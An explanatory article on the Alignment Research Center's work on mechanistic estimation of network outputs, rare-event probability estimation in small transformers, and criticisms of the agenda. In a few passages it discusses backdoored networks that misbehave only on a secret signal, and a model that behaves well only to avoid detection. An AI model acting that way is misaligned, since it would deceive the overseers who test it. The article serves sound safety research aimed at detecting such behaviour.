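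Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that picks out a particular question about the network. The principle is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation R, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which

E_c[(G(θ, R, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Here E means an average and Var a variance. The right side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and G is allowed about as much time as those runs take. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. The context is random because otherwise R could contain the answer.

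G must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC explains but does not formally define. Roughly, G may not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones without a reason. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network nearly always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average output, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ until an explanation shows why the other inputs should also give 1.

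ARC's argument for the principle is that any surprising average has either a structural cause or a small random one. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if the circuit depends on only ten of its bits, R can specify those ten, and G can check all 1,024 combinations. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that the principle is bold, since it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

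Matching sampling would not be enough to detect very rare events. An event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, so with a budget of a million runs the principle permits an error of about 10⁻¹², and an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones. The safety application depends on this separate assumption.

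### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. Let T be a training procedure that turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of data, into trained weights T(s). The conjecture is that every T has a companion procedure E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and satisfies the inequality above on average over both c and s.

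Because E has the seed, it can follow the training step by step and record structure as it forms, so the training history could supply information that arbitrary weights do not. Someone with only the weights may be unable to find a cryptographic backdoor, but a procedure that followed training could record the key when the trainer inserted the backdoor. In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, Hilton likewise says an estimator may need advice that points out a backdoor. If explaining the network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

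Even if this conjecture is true, it guarantees accuracy only on average over seeds, so the estimate could be badly wrong for a rare training run. The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. That is acceptable when the user runs E, but a dishonest trainer could supply a false explanation. ARC estimates that making explanations checkable would multiply the running time by the number of weights, which it does not expect to be practical.

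### Progress on random problems

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started with problems that have no trained structure. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction x has a non-negative dot product with each of k given random vectors, which is also the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. The algorithm takes the vectors one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the function that indicates whether x has a non-negative dot product with every vector so far. It is competitive with sampling in theory and in experiments. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes general methods that also cover the number of solutions to random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices.

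The main result of 2026 is an algorithm by Wu and colleagues that estimates a random-weight multilayer perceptron's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any input. It calculates the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The first cumulants are the means and covariances, and the rest measure how the activations' joint distribution departs from a normal one. In wide random networks the high-order cumulants have little effect, so the algorithm can drop them.

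For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they proved that the method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the width. Their experiments used ReLU networks of width 256:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once it tracks fourth-order cumulants |

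They also estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million, a hundred times lower than that many samples could detect. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. These are large gains, but even that lowest probability is ten orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹⁸.

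The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it does not cover trained weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate as the weights stop being random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers the public at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on these algorithms. The contest uses random networks too. AIcrowd, which runs it with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

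### The first trained layer

The theoretical work closest to real training concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights and the first stays random. ARC does not expect its method for random networks to work here, because some choices of second-layer weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest.

The new approach approximates the network by a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. ARC believes a companion procedure can learn these coefficients in parallel with gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025 ARC could do this quickly enough only when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and it was still working on the more general case.

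For deeper networks, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests that the explanation could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, which would also compress the weights efficiently. If all structure that misleads an estimator also makes the weights compressible, methods for random weights might work on what remains after compression. Simplicity bias gives some reason to expect compressible functions, but this idea requires weights that are compressible and quick to reconstruct. ARC doesn't know whether a companion procedure could always find the compression in the time that training takes.

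### Rare outputs of small transformers

Researchers have also tried methods without guarantees for estimating low probabilities in trained language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with about 4.3 billion samples for each of eight types of random text. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

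Importance sampling, which did best, searches for inputs that make the event more likely, samples those more often, and corrects the estimate for the changed frequencies. A second approach splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The second approach did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

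Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 256 output bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. A network that misbehaves only when it receives a secret signal could pose the same difficulty.

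In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Parulekar and Liu's method works on the final activations and breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, nine successive steps, each with a probability of 1/10, give an overall probability of 10⁻⁹.

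When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the two-part method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the two-part method did best because it tends to overestimate. That bias could be useful in a safety test, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are upper bounds. The new method's estimates were sometimes far too low, because it samples from a simplified distribution of activations that can miss their true extremes.

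All these models are tiny, and the event is a single token rather than a long series of actions. Hilton acknowledges that ARC has not shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers. A trained model contains a lot of structure, and a mechanistic estimator would have to find and use all of it.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. He doubts that anyone can create a formal language for the informal arguments ARC needs, since mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time without creating one. He reports that ARC's researchers usually gave their full plan a 10–20% chance of success, and he thinks the chance is lower.

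His greatest concern is what he calls empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network can explain this pattern beyond the fact that it appears in the training text. We have to take some facts like this as given in any explanation. But if we also take it as given that "the model behaves well when asked to", we could miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

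Matolcsi also worries that a procedure rewarded for good explanations might waste effort. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. The procedure might then use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he argues that the estimator's errors could hide a tiny probability of catastrophe.

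ARC replied in 2026 that the plan has changed since he left. The explanation should now describe the structure that training has put into the network, rather than account for a chosen list of behaviours, while the estimator uses its own computing time for unimportant details. ARC now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. That would leave only facts about the outside data unexplained, and the procedure should favour simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", over ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

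This answers the objection in principle, but relies on a measure of how simple facts are that ARC has not yet tested on a trained network. ARC has postponed that work until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a program interpreter. Its researchers concede that any realistic safety application will have to deal with empirical data.

### Explanations for computers

The explanation in the matching sampling principle may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so it doesn't conflict with the limits on short explanations. ARC intends a computer, rather than a person, to read it and answer questions such as how often the network triggers the catastrophe detector. If the conjectures and ARC's further hopes for trained networks are correct, developers could get a guarantee about a network's behaviour that holds on average over training runs,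 without understanding how the network works.
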